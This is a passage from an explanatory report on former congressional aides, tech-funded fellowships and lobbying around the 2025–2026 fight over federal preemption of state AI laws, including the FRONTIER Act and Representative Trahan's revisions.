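Think tanks also employ former aides, some of whom work with advocacy groups as well. Thallam was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, while he was lobbying for ARI, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Short Biography*. Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's AI policy work, sits on ARI's board of advisers. Aalok Mehta, who heads the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, was once a senior appropriations staffer in the House. His government career also included technology policy jobs at the White House and the Federal Communications Commission, according to CSIS.

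People also move in the other direction. TechCongress has placed 146 technologists in Congress since 2015. Its founder, Travis Moore, was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains people who already work there. FAI also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

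Critics object that outside organisations pay people who help write the law. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first major backer and also funded ARI, so it has supported both fellows inside Congress and a group that lobbies Congress. Other critics object to fellowships' ties to technology companies, which have a direct financial stake in AI rules. The House cooling-off rule depends on congressional pay, so it probably does not cover fellows paid entirely by outside organisations.

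Horizon says it does not steer fellows to particular offices and now operates independently of Open Philanthropy, though its director, Remco Zwetsloot, would not say how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy says that many of its grantees do not share its concern about catastrophic risk, and denies that it or its grantees are acting for financial gain. This is a fair answer to a charge of profiteering but a weaker one to the worry about influence, because a funder with sincere beliefs about AI can shape policy as much as one with shares in an AI company.

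The main defence of fellowships is that Congress has too few people who understand the technology. Hammond says aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Without their own experts, offices rely on briefings from companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2025, and Google spent $16.5 million. Many of the people who know most about AI work for such companies, at salaries Congress cannot match. An office that turned away an outside-funded fellow might become more dependent on lobbyists.

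Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the fellowships do some good, particularly if the fellows stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Congress used to have more expertise of its own. From 1972 until the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees under a board of legislators split evenly between the parties. Congress now gets some of that advice from a team at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which Kosar calls "better than nothing". The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

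The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta and Google together spent slightly less than that on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of FAI thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, and few members are willing to argue for more.

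## Did the former aides change the fight over state AI laws?

On the public evidence, the former aides probably didn't change the fight much. The trade associations that hired them wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but two attempts failed in 2025, and by November 2026 the main House bill was moving towards letting stricter state laws survive. Senators, state officials and critics of published drafts brought about the clearest turning points. Private advice is rarely documented publicly, though, so a former aide may have influenced the outcome without outsiders knowing.

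| Date | Step | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Block them for 10 years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | Stop states enforcing them | Republicans dropped it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | Signed |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with a light national standard | Request to Congress |
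| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Override laws on AI development for three years | Draft, later rewritten |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bar new state duties on developers over catastrophic risk, with no end date | Introduced |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Keep state laws that protect people more than the bill does | Summary only |

### The moratorium and Blackburn's former aide

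House Republicans put the 10-year moratorium in a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes there, so this was the industry's best chance to get preemption without Democratic help. But officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors later asked Congress to remove it.

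On 17 June 2025, while the bill was in the Senate, CCIA (2025) announced that it had hired Michael Marn. He had handled technology and telecommunications as a legislative assistant to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and before that he was a policy analyst at the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. CCIA's head of federal affairs said that policymakers were making crucial decisions in areas like AI and that Marn's experience would help the association advise them.

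Blackburn then became central to the moratorium's defeat. At the end of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, its main Senate backer, on a five-year version with exceptions for state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She withdrew her support a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak, and sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. On 1 July, two weeks after CCIA announced Marn's hire, the Senate adopted the amendment, and Cruz voted for it.

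Blackburn had her own reasons. Tennessee has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of artists' voices, and she had spent years promoting a federal bill on children's online safety. She does not object to national AI rules as such. Her own bill would require developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

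The Senate's cooling-off rule barred Marn from lobbying Blackburn's office for CCIA during those two weeks, regardless of his Senate salary. He could still use his knowledge of the office to advise his new colleagues on how she was likely to think, but she had strong reasons to disagree with the industry anyway.

This case alone proves little. The vote was so lopsided that no single lobbyist could have reversed it, and no public source shows what work CCIA gave Marn on the moratorium. A personal tie might matter more for a technical clause that a senator has never thought about than for a dispute over her own state's laws.

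### From the defence bill to the White House framework

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating language by November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

That month, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is therefore weak evidence of what preemption would save, though members of Congress who favored preemption could still cite it.

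Republicans disagreed about how far to preempt state AI laws. Some wanted to let states keep laws that protected children or prevented fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. ARI and its allies also wanted safeguards for children, along with action on national security and the long-term risks of advanced models. Republicans dropped the preemption language from the defense bill.

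President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one put pressure on states in other ways. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the share of a federal broadband programme's money that was not needed to build networks.

The White House still needed Congress to replace state laws with a national standard, and its framework of March 2026 asked for one that was "minimally burdensome". The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the framework. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was also positive but warned that overly restrictive rules might end up in court.

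Lobbyists who had concentrated on the White House then turned to Congress. Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) quotes one of them, Greta Joynes, a former Republican aide who runs the technology practice at Brownstein, Marn's old firm. She said the framework moved the focus of lobbying "down the street to the Capitol". Her account shows that a former aide worked on the preemption fight, but it does not connect her to any change in a bill.

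AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) named the expected negotiators, all four of them serving officials. Ali Nouri, policy director to Senator Maria Cantwell, would lead for Senate Commerce Committee Democrats. Cyrus Artz and B.J. Koohmaraie worked on AI for the two most senior House Republicans, and Ryan Baasch for the White House. Cantwell had been the lead Democratic negotiator during both preemption attempts in 2025 and now said she was committed to developing a federal standard. Republicans would need the votes of at least seven Senate Democrats to pass one.

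### Three versions of a House bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June. It combined preemption with new duties for large AI developers. They would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits twice a year and pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

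The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives examples from a document that Trahan's office published. California could no longer have required developers to post summaries of their training data, and federal rules would have replaced the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois.

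ITI praised the draft and said it looked forward to working with Congress on preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake". Earlier that week, ARI had begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection in return for preemption. House Democrats also rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

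Bullock (2026), who works at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, took a similar view to the Alliance for Secure AI in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but that it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

Michael Richards, formerly of the Chamber of Commerce, once worked for another of the draft's sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin. But he had probably left Franklin's office at least three years before the draft appeared, and Franklin was only one of six sponsors. The connection is a reason to look for influence, but it doesn't show that there was any.

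Obernolte and Trahan revised the AI safety part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. All six sponsors continued to support it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties would increase with a developer's revenue and spending on AI. The largest developers would need a licensed outside body to assess whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

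Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the section targets.

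The July text covered fewer state laws than the June draft but would have restricted them for longer, because it dropped the three-year limit. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the removal of that limit. Carson also pointed out that preemption would begin immediately, although the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. Until then, states could not add safeguards and the federal replacement would be incomplete.

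Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, publicly opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far, then supported the July bill after the sponsors narrowed that clause. *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, credits the group's feedback as a big reason for the bill's strength. Trahan had an interest in showing that she had won over a critic, but the order of events supports her account.

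Bullock also became more favourable, calling the new version the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it too, even though he advises ARI, which still opposed the preemption clause. Both statements appear in *What They're Saying*, in which Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected endorsements from nine organisations, none of them a technology trade association.

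In September, Trahan joined Representative Don Beyer in a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). On 19 November she published a summary of her bill, which her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, called "updated". The new version replaced the July clause with floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive.

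That is a poor result for companies that wanted one set of rules. When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the dispute on 29 November, Trahan had not released the bill's full text, and CCIA's view of a federal floor was still unclear. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Reaching aides without hiring them

A trade association can also influence Congress through aides who still work there. From 26 to 28 May 2026, the ITI Institute, a charity whose parent organisation is ITI, took House aides to Austin, Texas, to learn about AI and the hardware behind it. The aides visited the University of Texas and companies including Google, Dell, Amazon and Samsung. ITI's general counsel and a policy director from Nvidia spoke at the first dinner.

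*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen aides went on the trip and that the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared four days after they returned. But ITI Institute's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), filed with the House, lists 12 people, two of whom did not attend, including an aide to Representative Valerie Foushee. It gives the other ten's return date as 28 May, seven days before the draft came out.

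Three of the ten were lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles AI legislation, so the institute reached people who could affect the bill. It had invited more than 70 aides. Artz, Koohmaraie and staff of three of the draft's six sponsors were among those invited but did not go. The filing does not show whether the committee lawyers helped write the draft.

The timing suggests that the trip had little influence on the draft bill, which came out about a week later. Roll Call described the draft as "long-expected", and it is unlikely that anyone wrote much of its 269 pages in that week. The trip's published agenda covered chips, energy, robotics and data centres, with no session on state laws. ITI did not get the preemption it wanted in the later negotiations, even if the trip affected them. The sponsors first narrowed the preemption clause, and Trahan then proposed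 letting stricter state laws remain in force.

Even so, sponsored trips have advantages over hiring former aides. The institute spent $1,774 on travel, lodging and meals for one of the ten current aides on the trip. At that rate, the whole group would have cost less than $18,000, far below a lobbyist's annual salary. The trip also let company representatives meet current staff from several committees and offices at once, without a cooling-off period. ARI's advertisements in Massachusetts did not depend on a former aide's contacts either.

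### Did the hires shape what the groups wanted?

If former aides changed their employers' minds, an association's position should shift after a hire. ITI's did not visibly shift: it asked for preemption in October 2025 and welcomed it in the June 2026 draft. CCIA argued for preemption after hiring Marn, but so did associations that had hired no one from Blackburn's office. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it. This test is hardly usable for BSA and NetChoice, because they hired their aides in 2021 and 2022, before the fight over a national moratorium began.

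The groups that changed position in 2026 were responding to new bill text. Public Knowledge moved from opposition to support when the sponsors narrowed preemption. ARI became more supportive of the bill as a whole but still objected to the preemption clause. The new text can explain both changes without the influence of a new employee.

Former aides may agree with their employers because they chose groups that already shared their views, not because either side influenced the other. Suppose ten aides favour preemption and join trade associations that support it, while ten oppose it and join advocacy groups that do too. A year later, all twenty could still agree with their employers without anyone having changed position. Groups also have little reason to hire a lobbyist who disagrees with them on their main issue.

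A better test would compare similar groups before and after only one of them hired an aide, or trace a clause to a draft that the aide supplied. Public records rarely allow either, because lobbying reports give little detail. For example, Doug Calidas may well have helped shape ARI's objections to the bill, given his senior policy role, but Carson made the public statements.

Other explanations have better support. State officials from both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium, and after Blackburn abandoned the compromise, no workable middle position remained. Events outside Congress also changed the debate. Bullock dates a marked shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously. That helps explain why the June draft, unlike earlier attempts, paired preemption with audits and fines.

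The move to floor preemption came 16 days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. ARI and others had been pressing Trahan over state laws since June, so the election may not have caused her revision. But it made their objections harder to ignore, because from January any AI bill will need Democratic support in the House as well as the Senate.
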